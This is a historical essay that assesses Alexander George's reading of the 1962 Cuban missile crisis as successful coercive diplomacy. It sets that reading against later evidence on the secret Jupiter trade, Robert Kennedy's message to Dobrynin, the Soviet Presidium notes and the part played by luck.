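# The Cuban missile crisis as Alexander George's case of coercive diplomacy, and its later reappraisal

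## The crisis of October 1962 and how George explained Kennedy's success

The Cuban missile crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly sent to Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded that Khrushchev remove them, ordered a naval blockade of weapons shipments to the island and readied forces for an air strike and an invasion. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home. Many historians regard those two weeks as the closest the world has come to nuclear war.

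The American political scientist Alexander George treated the crisis as his clearest example of successful coercive diplomacy, by which he meant backing a demand with a threat, and often with an inducement, to make an opponent stop or undo an action he has already begun. George studied the subject at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, and then at Stanford University. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons, 1971) compared Cuba with two other American attempts, in Laos in 1961 and against North Vietnam in 1965. The second edition (George and Simons, 1994) raised the number of cases to seven. Recordings of Kennedy's meetings and documents from Soviet archives have given historians grounds for two other explanations of the outcome: that Kennedy traded American missiles for Soviet ones, and that luck kept the two countries out of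 war.

### The events

George pieced the sequence together in his chapter on Cuba for the 1971 book, mostly from the memoirs of Kennedy's aides and from journalists' accounts.

- Sunday 14 October: an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites in western Cuba where Soviet crews were preparing medium-range missiles.
- Tuesday 16 October: Kennedy learned of the find and assembled a group of advisers, the ExComm. Intelligence specialists expected the missiles to be ready to fire in about ten days.
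- 17 to 21 October: in secret, the ExComm weighed an air strike, which Kennedy and most of the group had favoured at first, against a blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade.
- Monday 22 October: Kennedy told the public about the missiles, demanded their removal and announced the blockade, which he called a quarantine.
- Wednesday 24 October: the quarantine took effect, and fourteen Soviet ships stopped or turned back.
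- Friday 26 October: the US Navy boarded its first vessel, the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered ship under Soviet charter. In a private letter Khrushchev suggested that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba.
- Saturday 27 October: in a public letter Khrushchev asked for more, the removal of the Jupiters, American nuclear missiles, from Turkey. A Soviet missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba. That evening Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took the American reply to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.
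- Sunday 28 October: Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms.

### What George meant by coercive diplomacy

George wanted the term "coercive diplomacy" to cover only one use of threats. He and Simons present it as defensive and as a response to something the opponent has already done. Blackmail uses threats aggressively, to make a victim give up something of value without a fight. Deterrence comes before the opponent acts and uses threats to dissuade him from doing so. Kennedy had tried deterrence in September 1962, when he warned publicly that he would not tolerate offensive weapons in Cuba.

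The strategist Thomas Schelling had already introduced a broader term, compellence, which writers applied to coercive diplomacy, blackmail and sometimes deterrence. George avoided it because he thought it blurred the distinction between defence and aggression and implied relying almost entirely on threats, when a government can also persuade and compromise. But his own definition has a weakness, because whether a threat is defensive depends on which status quo one starts from. Khrushchev maintained that he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba from an American attack.

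Coercive diplomacy can use force only in small, "exemplary" amounts, enough to show that more will follow. A government that destroys the missiles from the air is using an ordinary military strategy, because it removes them without persuading the opponent to do so. Larger demands are also harder to achieve. It is easiest to make an opponent stop short of his goal, harder to make him undo what he has done, and hardest to make him change his own government.

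Anyone who adopts the strategy must decide what to demand, whether and how to create a sense of urgency, what punishment to threaten and how to make it believable, and whether to add an inducement. The logic assumes an opponent who compares what he would lose by complying with what he would lose by refusing. In symbols, which George did not use, the opponent complies when C − I < p × P, where C is his loss from meeting the demand, I is the value of the inducement, P is the harm of the punishment, and p is his estimate of the chance that the punishment will come.

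George's most useful point about the demand is that it affects both sides of this comparison. A bigger demand raises C. If it also goes beyond the coercing state's own vital interests, the opponent has reason to doubt that the state will run great risks for it, so p falls. A modest demand can produce what George called an asymmetry of motivation, in which the opponent believes the coercing state cares more about the issue than he does. Inducements can also help, since a threat that would fail alone may work when combined with a real concession, as in the carrot-and-stick approach. George did not think the scheme could predict anything by itself, because he thought these quantities were unlikely to be measurable in a live crisis.

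In 1971 George and colleagues described a range with two ends, which the second edition divided into four variants:

- In an ultimatum, the coercing state states a demand, a time limit and a credible threat.
- In a tacit ultimatum, it conveys the same three things but leaves one of them implied.
- In a gradual turning of the screw, it announces that pressure will rise step by step, without a deadline.
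- In the try-and-see approach, it makes a demand, takes one limited step and waits to see what happens before it decides on another.

George ranked the variants from strong to weak by the form of the threat, largely regardless of how much force was used. In Laos in April 1961 Kennedy only ordered American advisers to put on their uniforms, but George counted this as part of a strong variant because the opponents could see it as the first step towards intervention. He counted Lyndon Johnson's bombing of North Vietnam in 1965 as weak.

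### From the quarantine to the ultimatum

In the ExComm's first week, advocates of an air strike objected that a naval blockade could not remove missiles already in Cuba, and advocates of the blockade conceded the point. George's chapter is largely an account of how Kennedy came to choose the blockade even though he accepted this objection.

Kennedy demanded only that the Soviets remove the missiles, and did not use the crisis to try to overthrow Fidel Castro or drive Soviet influence from Cuba. The American motive was strong, but more political than military. By the estimates George used, the missiles in Cuba or on their way would have increased the destructive power Soviet forces could deliver against American targets by about half, without giving them a good first-strike capability. Kennedy and his advisers worried more about the political gains Khrushchev could draw from a success, especially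 in a new confrontation over Berlin, and about the credibility of American commitments if Kennedy did not act on his September warning. For Khrushchev, removing the missiles would be a painful retreat, but it would leave his ally in power. He would have had far more reason to resist a demand for Castro's removal.

Kennedy's choice also rested on his judgment of Khrushchev. According to his brother, Kennedy believed that Khrushchev was rational and would change course if he had enough time and saw enough determination. George thought this judgment decisive. Kennedy also feared that Khrushchev had thought him weak since the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and their summit in Vienna that year, and that words would not correct the impression. "He has to see you move," Kennedy had said, and the quarantine let him do that without killing anyone.

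Nobody had worked out how the quarantine would get the missiles removed. The ExComm considered an ultimatum only as a prelude to the air strike. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter and adviser, tried to draft a private letter threatening an attack unless Khrushchev gave way, but every version seemed to him like something no great power could accept. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that a blockade would "maintain the options" because if it failed, Kennedy could tighten it or go on to an air strike. In the accounts available to George, no one proposed making the blockade more coercive by threatening an air strike with a deadline.

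Kennedy's speech of 22 October made a clear demand but was vague about punishment and timing. He said that further action would be justified if work on the sites continued, but the next step he named was extending the quarantine to other cargo. He set no deadline and told Americans that "many months of sacrifice and self-discipline lie ahead". On the same day he removed an explicit threat of an American attack from a speech that Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, was about to give. George concluded that the vagueness was deliberate and that the speech, an example of the try-and-see approach, fell far short of an ultimatum.

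The try-and-see approach was enough for the shipments still at sea. The quarantine worked almost like an ultimatum, because American warships stood between the Soviet vessels and Cuba, and the vessels' approach set the time limit. Khrushchev could find out whether Kennedy was bluffing only by sending ships into the quarantine line, and he held back those that presumably carried weapons. George suspected that the navy's pursuit of Soviet submarines had helped convince him, but called this speculation.

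Kennedy put off serious bargaining, though he and several advisers expected from early on that they would have to concede something. "Concessions must come at the end of negotiations, not at the beginning," Robert Kennedy told Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide. The president cut a call for a summit from his speech. On the evening of 23 October, alarmed by a report that the Soviet ships still had orders to go through, he again considered meeting Khrushchev and again dropped the idea. George approved of the delay because he thought that Khrushchev, while he still believed Kennedy was weak, would have demanded concessions Kennedy could not make.

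By Friday 26 October the quarantine had held but had not removed any missiles from Cuba. American intelligence counted at least thirty medium-range missiles on the island (the true number was forty-two), and work on the sites was continuing at full speed. Kennedy first ordered extra low-level flights and had officials prepare to add petroleum to the list of banned goods. Khrushchev then opened the bargaining by offering to withdraw the missiles in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba.

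George noticed that Khrushchev would have done better to stop work on the missile sites without dismantling anything, but did not do so in time. Kennedy was hurrying because the missiles were unfinished, so a halt would have eased the pressure on him, and Khrushchev could have taken his time bargaining for larger concessions. Instead, Khrushchev let the work continue while he raised his demand, which helped create the urgency that Kennedy had so far failed to convey.

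Kennedy changed his approach on Saturday 27 October, after the loss of the U-2. His formal letter accepted the exchange that Khrushchev had proposed on Friday and contained no threat. Robert Kennedy made the threat orally when he handed the letter to Dobrynin. By his own later account, he said that the United States needed a commitment by the next day, and that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, the Americans would. He described this as not "an ultimatum but a statement of fact", which fits the idea of a tacit ultimatum. He also gave a private assurance that the Jupiters would soon leave Turkey, on condition that nobody treated this as part of the formal settlement. In George's reading, the president improvised the whole step at the last minute, without following a plan.

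George thought both the concessions and the threat in the message mattered. He called the pledge and the assurance "a genuine payment", more than a way to save Khrushchev's face, and thought anyone who left them out would misread the case. But he held that they would not have been enough without the threat, and that the pressure of the preceding week had led Khrushchev to settle for less. This claim about Khrushchev's motives is the part of his account most open to challenge, because George had no Soviet records and his only source for much of the exchange with Dobrynin was Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir. He did have a speech of December 1962 in which Khrushchev spoke of warnings, received on 27 October, that an attack would come within two or three days. Those warnings are consistent with the threat, though Khrushchev attributed them to Cuban comrades and "other sources" and mentioned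 no ultimatum.

George did not claim that Kennedy had decided to carry out the threat, and thought he probably would not have ordered an air strike at once if Khrushchev had refused. McNamara said later that he would have recommended tightening the blockade first.

### Vietnam and the wrong lesson

George admired Kennedy's handling of the crisis and defended it against critics who thought it reckless, but he wrote the book as a warning. The British politician Denis Healey had said that the case could serve as a model in any textbook of diplomacy; George hoped that the textbooks would record Kennedy's difficulties too. He concluded that the most important lesson of the success was that coercive diplomacy is "extremely difficult" to apply even with overall military superiority. Advocates of nuclear superiority and advocates of strong conventional forces each credited the victory to the forces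 they favored. George answered that both overlooked how hard it had been for Kennedy to turn any of that strength into influence without a war.

George mainly argued against the belief that such crises are a matter of "national guts", so that an opponent facing superior power will back down if the president looks firm enough. He and his colleagues thought, plausibly, that this reading of Cuba may have encouraged Johnson's advisers in the winter of 1964–65, when they considered bombing North Vietnam to make its leaders stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South.

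The bombing that followed, from February to April 1965, lacked most of what had worked in 1962. Johnson set no deadline, never explicitly threatened heavier punishment, and pursued several aims at once. He was also asking Hanoi's leaders to give up a victory that seemed within reach and that they saw as the unification of their country, so the asymmetry of motivation favored them. By mid-April both Hanoi and Moscow had called his bluff, and the air campaign turned into a long effort to wear North Vietnam down.

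Hawks concluded that Johnson should have hit harder and faster. George replied that the strong variant of coercive diplomacy had never really been available. In 1971 he listed eight conditions that favoured it. All eight were present in Laos and Cuba, but perhaps six were missing in Vietnam. Johnson did have a strong motive and usable military options, which were roughly what the believers in firmness thought sufficient. George's basic criticism of the Johnson administration was that it failed to see that the situation was wrong for the strategy, however skilfully anyone carried it out.

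### Seven cases, two successes

The second edition tested these ideas on a wider set of American attempts.

| Case | Demand | Strongest variant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Withdraw from China | Tacit ultimatum, through an oil embargo | Failure, war |
| Laos, 1961–62 | Halt the advance and accept a cease-fire | Tacit ultimatum | Success |
| Cuba, 1962 | Remove the missiles | Tacit ultimatum | Success |
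| North Vietnam, 1965 | Stop aiding the Viet Cong | Short of an ultimatum | Failure |
| Nicaragua, 1980s | Change the government | Short of an ultimatum | Ambiguous |
| Libya, 1986 | Stop supporting terrorism | Short of an ultimatum | Ambiguous |
| Iraq, 1990–91 | Leave Kuwait | Ultimatum | Failure, war |

George and Simons also revised the list of favourable conditions. They dropped usable military options because a state can also coerce by economic and other means. They added strong leadership and international support. The eight revised conditions are a clear objective, strong motivation, an asymmetry of motivation in the coercing state's favour, a sense of urgency, strong leadership, adequate domestic and international support, the opponent's fear of unacceptable escalation, and clear terms of settlement. Their table of results has nine rows because it separates domestic from international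 support.

George and his colleagues thought four of the conditions were especially important: asymmetry of motivation, urgency, fear of escalation and clear terms. Only Laos and Cuba had all four, and no other case clearly had more than one.

The seven cases are good evidence against the belief that firmness works. American leaders used some form of ultimatum in four of them, and two of those four ended in war. In 1941 the demand was so large that Japan's leaders preferred to attack a stronger country. In 1991 the United States had a clear objective, a strong motive, wide support and an enormous army in place, and Saddam Hussein still did not leave Kuwait.

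The table is much weaker as evidence for the four conditions. There are more conditions than cases, so comparing the cases cannot separate the effect of one condition from that of another. George and Simons chose the cases rather than sampling them, so two successes in seven does not show how often coercive diplomacy succeeds. They counted urgency as present only where someone issued an ultimatum, and they acknowledged that the table therefore cannot settle whether an ultimatum is required. Sorting the cases also involved judgment. In 1971 George wrote that Johnson had in effect asked Hanoi to undo its gains, but the later edition lists the same demand among those that only require an opponent to stop.

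The larger problem is that three of the four conditions are beliefs in the opponent's mind, and the scholars who judged whether he held them already knew whether he had given in. George warned that explaining a failure by saying the threat was not credible enough is circular, unless there are records of how the other side made its decision. He and Simons therefore declined to call any of the four conditions strictly necessary or sufficient, and said only that they favour success. The two successes are also not fully independent, because the same president dealt with the same Soviet leader in both, about eighteen months apart, and each man hoped for better relations afterwards.

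## Whether the missiles were forced out or traded out

George had to infer Khrushchev's beliefs from his actions. Historians now have notes from meetings of the Presidium, the leadership body that met with Khrushchev during the crisis, and recordings of Kennedy's meetings. Some of them have concluded that Khrushchev withdrew the missiles mainly because Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey, and much less because of Kennedy's threats.

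There is a serious case that the missiles were traded out. Khrushchev stated his terms in his letters of 26 and 27 October, and Kennedy accepted most of them. Kennedy had also prepared to trade the Jupiters openly if a secret promise was not enough. He and his aides then hid the trade, so for years the public saw only a demand, a show of force and a retreat. Even the ultimatum looks doubtful, because the Soviet ambassador reported to Moscow that Robert Kennedy had called it a request.

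### How the trade came to light

For about 25 years, most accounts treated the crisis as Kennedy's "finest hour", as the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* puts it. In these accounts, Kennedy refused to trade the fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and his resolve made Khrushchev back down.

Kennedy's advisers had discussed such a trade in the first week. In the National Security Council (1962) minutes for 20 October, a speaker who was evidently McNamara argued that the United States would have to offer something in return for the missiles, perhaps its own missiles in Turkey and Italy. He thought an ultimatum was too risky.

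The first public hint of a trade came in 1969 in *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir. He wrote that he had refused Dobrynin any quid pro quo but had told him that the president had long wanted the Jupiters out and that they would be gone soon after the crisis. In a volume of memoirs published in 1974, Khrushchev said outright that Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal, though he called the pledge symbolic because the missiles were obsolete. Kennedy's former officials went on insisting that there had been no deal.

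At a conference in Moscow in January 1989, Dobrynin complained that *Thirteen Days* understated the agreement, and Sorensen admitted that he had edited the book. Sorensen said Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal, but he had cut the passage because the deal was still secret. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, has published his admission alongside Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which first appeared in English in 1994. George's main source for the exchange was therefore a text that one of Kennedy's aides had altered on this point.

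Rusk, the secretary of state, proposed the private assurance to a group that met in the president's office on the evening of 27 October, after the full ExComm had broken up. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later listed the nine men present: the two Kennedys, Rusk, McNamara, Bundy himself, Sorensen, George Ball, Roswell Gilpatric and Llewellyn Thompson. They agreed to tell nobody else, which excluded Vice President Johnson, the director of the CIA, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Turkish government. Bundy wrote that they "denied in every forum that there was any deal."

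Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing. On 29 October Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy an unsigned letter from Khrushchev that described the exchange, and Kennedy handed it back the next day. Their accounts of that second meeting differ sharply. Kennedy told Rusk that the letter had misrepresented his conversation with Dobrynin (Office of the Attorney General, *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General*, 1962). Dobrynin told Moscow that Kennedy had confirmed an "understanding" on Turkey but would give only his word (*Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, 1962). The United States removed its missiles from Turkey in the spring of 1963, according to the Atomic Archive's *Documents of the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

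The secrecy harmed Adlai Stevenson, who had argued inside the government for offering concessions. That December an article in the *Saturday Evening Post* accused him of having wanted "a Munich". Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes later accounts in which Kennedy conferred with the reporters while they wrote it, and argues that the false story of the crisis taught a generation of American policymakers to rely on force. This only partly fits George's worry about Vietnam. Johnson did not know about the trade when he considered bombing North Vietnam, but his advisers McNamara, Bundy and Rusk had all been present when it was discussed.

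### What Kennedy said about a trade

The best evidence for the bargain is what Kennedy himself said in meetings he secretly recorded. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, made from those recordings, begin with his advisers trying to work out which of Khrushchev's two letters was the real offer. History News Network recounts the traditional story, in which Robert Kennedy solved the problem by suggesting that they accept the first letter and ignore the second.

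On the tapes, the president resisted this idea for much of the day. He told the group that the Jupiters had little military value, that he had already tried to get them out, and that Khrushchev's proposal would strike any rational person as "a very fair trade". He did not see how he could justify a war over Cuba if people learned that he could have avoided it by giving up the missiles in Turkey. He also doubted that Khrushchev would settle for less after making the demand in public. But Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, thought Khrushchev might still accept the pledge alone, because it would let him claim to have saved Cuba from an invasion.

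Kennedy prepared in case Thompson was wrong. Rusk revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had him dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University, calling on both sides to withdraw their missiles from Turkey and Cuba. If Rusk gave a further signal, Cordier would pass the statement to U Thant, the UN secretary-general, to issue as his own proposal. Kennedy could then have accepted an open trade without appearing to give in to Moscow. Khrushchev's acceptance the next morning made the signal unnecessary. The National Security Archive argues that the Cordier plan and the transcript together show Kennedy was a "diplomatic trader" looking for any way to avoid war. The plan is weaker evidence than the transcript because it depends on Rusk's memory after twenty-five years, and preparing a statement does not show that Kennedy had decided to use it.

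Khrushchev had not heard the discussion and knew nothing about Cordier, so Kennedy's willingness to concede more does not explain why Khrushchev accepted less. The tapes do weaken George's claim that Kennedy used coercion to reduce what he had to concede. By that evening Kennedy half expected to meet Khrushchev's full demand, and he seems to have been ready to do so. If he ended up conceding less, it was because Khrushchev thought him more willing to fight than he was. George could accept this fairly easily, because his asymmetry of motivation depends on what the opponent believes, and he had written that nobody fully tested the limits of Kennedy's own motivation.

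### Was it an ultimatum?

The tacit ultimatum George describes is the message Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin on the evening of 27 October. There are three accounts of it: Kennedy's *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962); *Thirteen Days*; and Dobrynin's *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962).

| | Kennedy's memorandum (30 October) | *Thirteen Days* (1969) | Dobrynin's cable (27 October) |
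|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A commitment "by at least tomorrow" | A commitment "by tomorrow" | A reply within a day if possible, as "a request, and not an ultimatum" |
| Threat | If the Soviets did not remove the bases, "we would remove them" | The same | Bombing "in the extreme case"; events might get out of control |
| Turkey | No deal; a sentence about settling the matter in four or five months has a line through it | No deal, but the missiles would soon be gone | The president was ready to agree; withdrawal would take four to five months, in secret |

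Dobrynin's account of what was said about Turkey is more reliable than Robert Kennedy's. Sorensen supported it, and the crossed-out sentence in Kennedy's memorandum gives the same number of months as Dobrynin does. Kennedy was also writing for the State Department's files at a time when he and Rusk wanted no trace of a deal.

It is harder to choose between the accounts of the deadline and the threat. The memorandum and the book agree closely, but they come from the same man, so they are not independent evidence. Dobrynin had reason to make the message sound polite, since an ambassador would not want to report that he had sat through an ultimatum. But his version matters most for explaining what moved Khrushchev, because it was the one that reached Moscow.

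Dobrynin's cable gives a much softer version. In it, Robert Kennedy's most urgent request was that the Soviets stop work on the sites and make the weapons unusable under international supervision, which is less than removing them. The president's letter, sent the same evening, did ask for their removal. Kennedy also told Dobrynin that if the United States bombed the bases, the Soviet government would "undoubtedly" respond in Europe and a real war would begin. In *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein called this a remarkable admission. A government that wants its threat believed should play down the cost of carrying it out, but Kennedy did the reverse. They concluded that the brothers were asking Khrushchev to help them get out of the crisis, and that this approach, together with the Jupiters, worked where threats alone might have failed.

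Their point about credibility holds for a threat to attack in cold blood. It is weaker against the other danger Kennedy described, in which the Americans fired back at the next attack on one of their planes and neither government could stop what followed. Schelling had called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Such a threat can work even if the other side does not believe the president would choose war, and telling Dobrynin how bad a war would be makes it stronger.

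Lebow and Stein themselves described the message as a "de facto ultimatum". All three of George's elements are in the cable, though Kennedy had blurred the time limit and the punishment. Dobrynin answered that his government would never accept an ultimatum, which suggests that he recognized the message as one. George's label is still defensible, but it fits this message less well than it fits the one in *Thirteen Days*.

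### What Khrushchev decided, and when

The Presidium's note-takers recorded four meetings that bear on the question. Their notes are short and often do not identify the speaker.

The first meeting began on the night of Kennedy's speech. *Protocol No. 60* (1962) of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee records that Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, doubted the Americans could attack at once and thought the speech looked like a pre-election stunt.

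By 25 October Khrushchev was talking about retreat. The official summary of that day's meeting, *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962), records that he ordered home a ship with "special cargo" and outlined an exchange in which the Soviet Union would dismantle the missiles and let UN inspectors check, and the United States would promise to leave Cuba alone. A second set of notes, taken by Aleksei Serov and published as *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), gives more of his reasoning. Khrushchev said that removing the missiles might be necessary and would not be capitulation, "because if we fire, they will also fire". He considered removing only the medium-range R-12s. He said that the United States would not attack Cuba, and he did not mention Turkey.

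Two days later Khrushchev increased his demands. *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) records the view that the Americans had probably decided against an invasion, although nobody could guarantee it. If the Soviet Union could also get rid of the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "then we will end up victorious". Khrushchev dictated the new letter himself and all his colleagues supported it, which rules out the theory, considered by some of Kennedy's advisers at the time, that hard-liners in the Kremlin had overruled him. In 1971 George suggested that Soviet leaders found Kennedy willing to promise not to invade and decided it was safe to ask for more, which now looks close to the truth.

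On 28 October Khrushchev gave in. *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) opens with an order to strike back if the Americans attacked, then records the words "We agree to dismantle the missile installations" and the dictation of the letter to Kennedy. Dobrynin's report on his talk with Robert Kennedy appears only later, in notes on a continuation of the session that list fewer people present. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who had early access to Soviet files for *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), likewise concluded that Khrushchev had proposed to retreat before the report reached the meeting.

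If this order of events is right, it is a problem for both sides of the argument. Khrushchev decided to give way before he received the cable reporting the secret promise about the Jupiters and Robert Kennedy's deadline, so neither could have influenced his decision. At that point he had only President Kennedy's formal letter, which offered the pledge and contained no threat.

Other testimony makes the timing less certain. Oleg Troyanovsky, an aide to Khrushchev, remembered reading Dobrynin's report aloud to the meeting and seeing the tension rise. In his memoirs, dictated from memory years later, Khrushchev described the report as the climax of the crisis and dwelt on its warning that events might escape the president's control. The report may have hastened a decision he had already put to his colleagues, or made it irreversible.

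### Invasion, nuclear weapons, the pledge and the Jupiters

Of Khrushchev's possible gains, the pledge not to invade Cuba probably mattered most. It appears in his plan of 25 October and his letter of 26 October, and it was enough for him on 28 October. He first raised the Jupiters on 27 October, as an extra that would turn a tolerable outcome into a victory. Thompson had read him better than the president had. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, goes further, arguing that an informal assurance about the Jupiters had no political value to Khrushchev and did not resolve the crisis. "No value" seems too strong, since Khrushchev tried hard to get the assurance in writing. It may have made the retreat easier to defend among the few colleagues who knew about it.

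Khrushchev's fear of an attack is harder to measure because his estimates of the danger kept changing. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, he believed on 24 October that war was imminent, after American forces went to the alert level just below open war. Serov's notes record him assuring the Presidium the next day that there would be no attack. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been keeping up his colleagues' spirits. Fursenko and Naftali connect his offer of 26 October to fresh intelligence that an invasion was near, and his higher demand the next morning to the fact that none had come. On this account, his demands rose when his fear subsided, which is what George would have expected. The exception is 25 October, when he was prepared to settle for the non-invasion pledge even while telling his colleagues that the Americans would not attack.

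Discussing Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok's *Blundering on the Brink* in *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Haas (2023) credits the outcome to both leaders' willingness to compromise. He quotes Khrushchev's remark that the important thing was "to save those who might die if the conflict continues". Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, which draws on archives in Ukraine, puts more weight on the two governments' inability to understand each other, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Khrushchev's changing estimates fit both accounts.

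The notes contain little about American nuclear superiority. Khrushchev described the nuclear danger as mutual and reminded his colleagues that they could strike the United States from Soviet territory. This is only weak evidence that superiority did not decide the outcome, since everyone in the room knew which side had more weapons and did not need to say so. McNamara and Bundy also denied in the early 1980s that superiority had settled the crisis, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship* recounts, but they were then campaigning against what they saw as Ronald Reagan's brinkmanship.

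Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba was an unusual inducement because it had value only if the United States might otherwise invade, and the troops gathering in Florida made that threat credible. The strongest evidence that the missiles were traded out is therefore also evidence of American pressure, so there is no clear answer to whether Khrushchev was bribed or frightened into removing them.

### Why a threat and a promise can work together

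George reads the settlement as the combined result of the pledge and the threat, neither of which was enough alone. Invented numbers can illustrate this in the comparison used earlier for his logic (C − I < p × P). Suppose that removing the missiles is a loss of 10 to Khrushchev (C), the pledge is worth 6 to him (I) and the expected punishment is 7 (p × P). The pledge and the threat each fall short of 10, but together they come to 13.

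The game theorist Frank Zagare reached a compatible conclusion in *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2014), which surveys attempts to model the crisis. He judged that explanations in the style of Schelling, which rely on threats, do not fit what most historians now think happened. In *Modeling threats and promises*, Zagare and Kilgour later analysed a "carrot and stick" game, in which one side combines threats with promises, and applied it to the Munich crisis of 1938. They found that the combination does not reliably prevent conflict. When the players are unsure of each other's preferences, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody challenges the status quo, but a failed fait accompli or all-out conflict also becomes possible. Kennedy and Khrushchev were unsure of each other's preferences in October 1962. Kennedy thought Khrushchev would hold out for the Jupiters,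 and Khrushchev did not know that Kennedy would have given them up in public.

### What is left of George's reading

George had a better answer to the revisionists than they sometimes acknowledge. Even from the edited text of *Thirteen Days*, he had concluded that removing the Jupiters was part of what Kennedy conceded. He also noticed that both sides were using coercion. While Kennedy was increasing the pressure, the Soviets were rushing to ready their missiles in Cuba to get a larger concession from him. The tapes support George's reading, since Kennedy spent much of 27 October arguing that he should make the trade.

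The Presidium notes give less support to George's account of the timing. In 1971 he rejected the view that Moscow had decided to yield by 25 or 26 October, partly because work on the sites continued. He was right that Khrushchev had not settled on final terms, since Khrushchev raised his demand on 27 October. But Khrushchev was already thinking of giving up at least some of the missiles on the second day of the quarantine, before Kennedy had set a deadline or offered anything. The notes suggest that the try-and-see approach had achieved more than George or Kennedy realised, and that the later ultimatum was less decisive.

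Kennedy also did not control all the pressure Khrushchev felt on the last night. Castro had warned Moscow to expect an American attack within one to three days, and a Soviet officer in Cuba had shot down the U-2 without the Kremlin's permission. According to History News Network, Khrushchev's son Sergei remembered his father's near-hysterical reaction to the news of the shootdown: "Everything is hanging by a thread as it is."

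## How much of the outcome was luck

Some of Kennedy's success may have been luck, because Castro's warning and the loss of the U-2 both put pressure on Khrushchev and nobody in Washington had planned either. Dean Acheson, who had been Truman's secretary of state and advised Kennedy during the crisis, thought most of it was luck. Reviewing *Thirteen Days* in 1969, he called the president "phenomenally lucky" to have got the missiles out without the air strike that Acheson had recommended. He wrote that Khrushchev "went to pieces" and need not have done so. Acheson also thought Kennedy had settled too soon. In a remark reprinted by The New York Review of Books, he complained that with "the thumb-screw on Khrushchev" the Americans should have given it another turn every day.

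George answered in his 1971 chapter that Acheson had left out the tacit ultimatum, the military preparations behind it and the concessions that came with it. Without them, Khrushchev's retreat looked like a simple loss of nerve. George granted that "good fortune was not missing from the equation", but wrote that by Saturday night Kennedy "had earned the remaining luck he needed".

The word "luck" is best kept for outcomes that depended on events neither leader controlled or knew of. By that definition, most of what Acheson described was not luck. Khrushchev chose to retreat, and Kennedy had correctly judged him capable of it. Acheson and George were arguing about why Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Later writers on luck mostly ask why no war started before he did, a question George's reply to Acheson barely addresses.

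George recorded one piece of luck at the start of the crisis. Officials had stopped U-2 flights over western Cuba on 10 September for fear of losing a plane, but they set the ban aside in time for the 14 October flight that found the missiles. Kennedy said later that if he had had to act in the first twenty-four hours, "I don't think we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did." If the missiles had been found later, he might not have had time to turn from the air strike to the blockade.

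### The submarines

George suspected that the hunt for Soviet submarines had helped turn Khrushchev's ships back. He based this on Robert Kennedy's account of the morning of 24 October, in which two Soviet ships came within a few miles of the quarantine line with a submarine between them. The president asked whether the first exchange could be with "almost anything but" a submarine, and McNamara told him there was no alternative. Minutes later they heard that some ships had stopped. In his conclusions George stated the link as fact, writing that the harassment of the submarines had "strongly impressed the opponent".

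Khrushchev seems to have given way at sea because of Kennedy's speech and the announced quarantine, before the navy had stopped a single vessel. Michael Dobbs, who reconstructed the ships' positions for *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), found that the ships carrying missiles had turned back on 23 October, about a day before the ExComm heard of it, and were hundreds of miles from the quarantine line by then. The records collected by the National Security Archive include sightings of submarines from 22 October, but the forced surfacings they describe in detail began on 27 October, four days after the ships turned back.

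The hunt for Soviet submarines created a danger that Washington did not know about. Four diesel submarines had left the Kola Bay, in the Soviet Arctic, on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. Their crews endured extreme heat and equipment breakdowns, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that such conditions, together with unreliable communications, might more than once have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons. Kennedy had discussed the practice depth charges that the navy would use as signals, and the Americans had issued a notice explaining the procedure. But Burr and Blanton (2002) point out in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the navy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. Kennedy therefore could not take them into account.

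On the evening of 27 October, when Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin, American destroyers brought one of the four submarines, B-59, to the surface. Several Soviet submariners later said that its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had come close to using his nuclear torpedo. Their accounts differ on when this happened and who stopped him.

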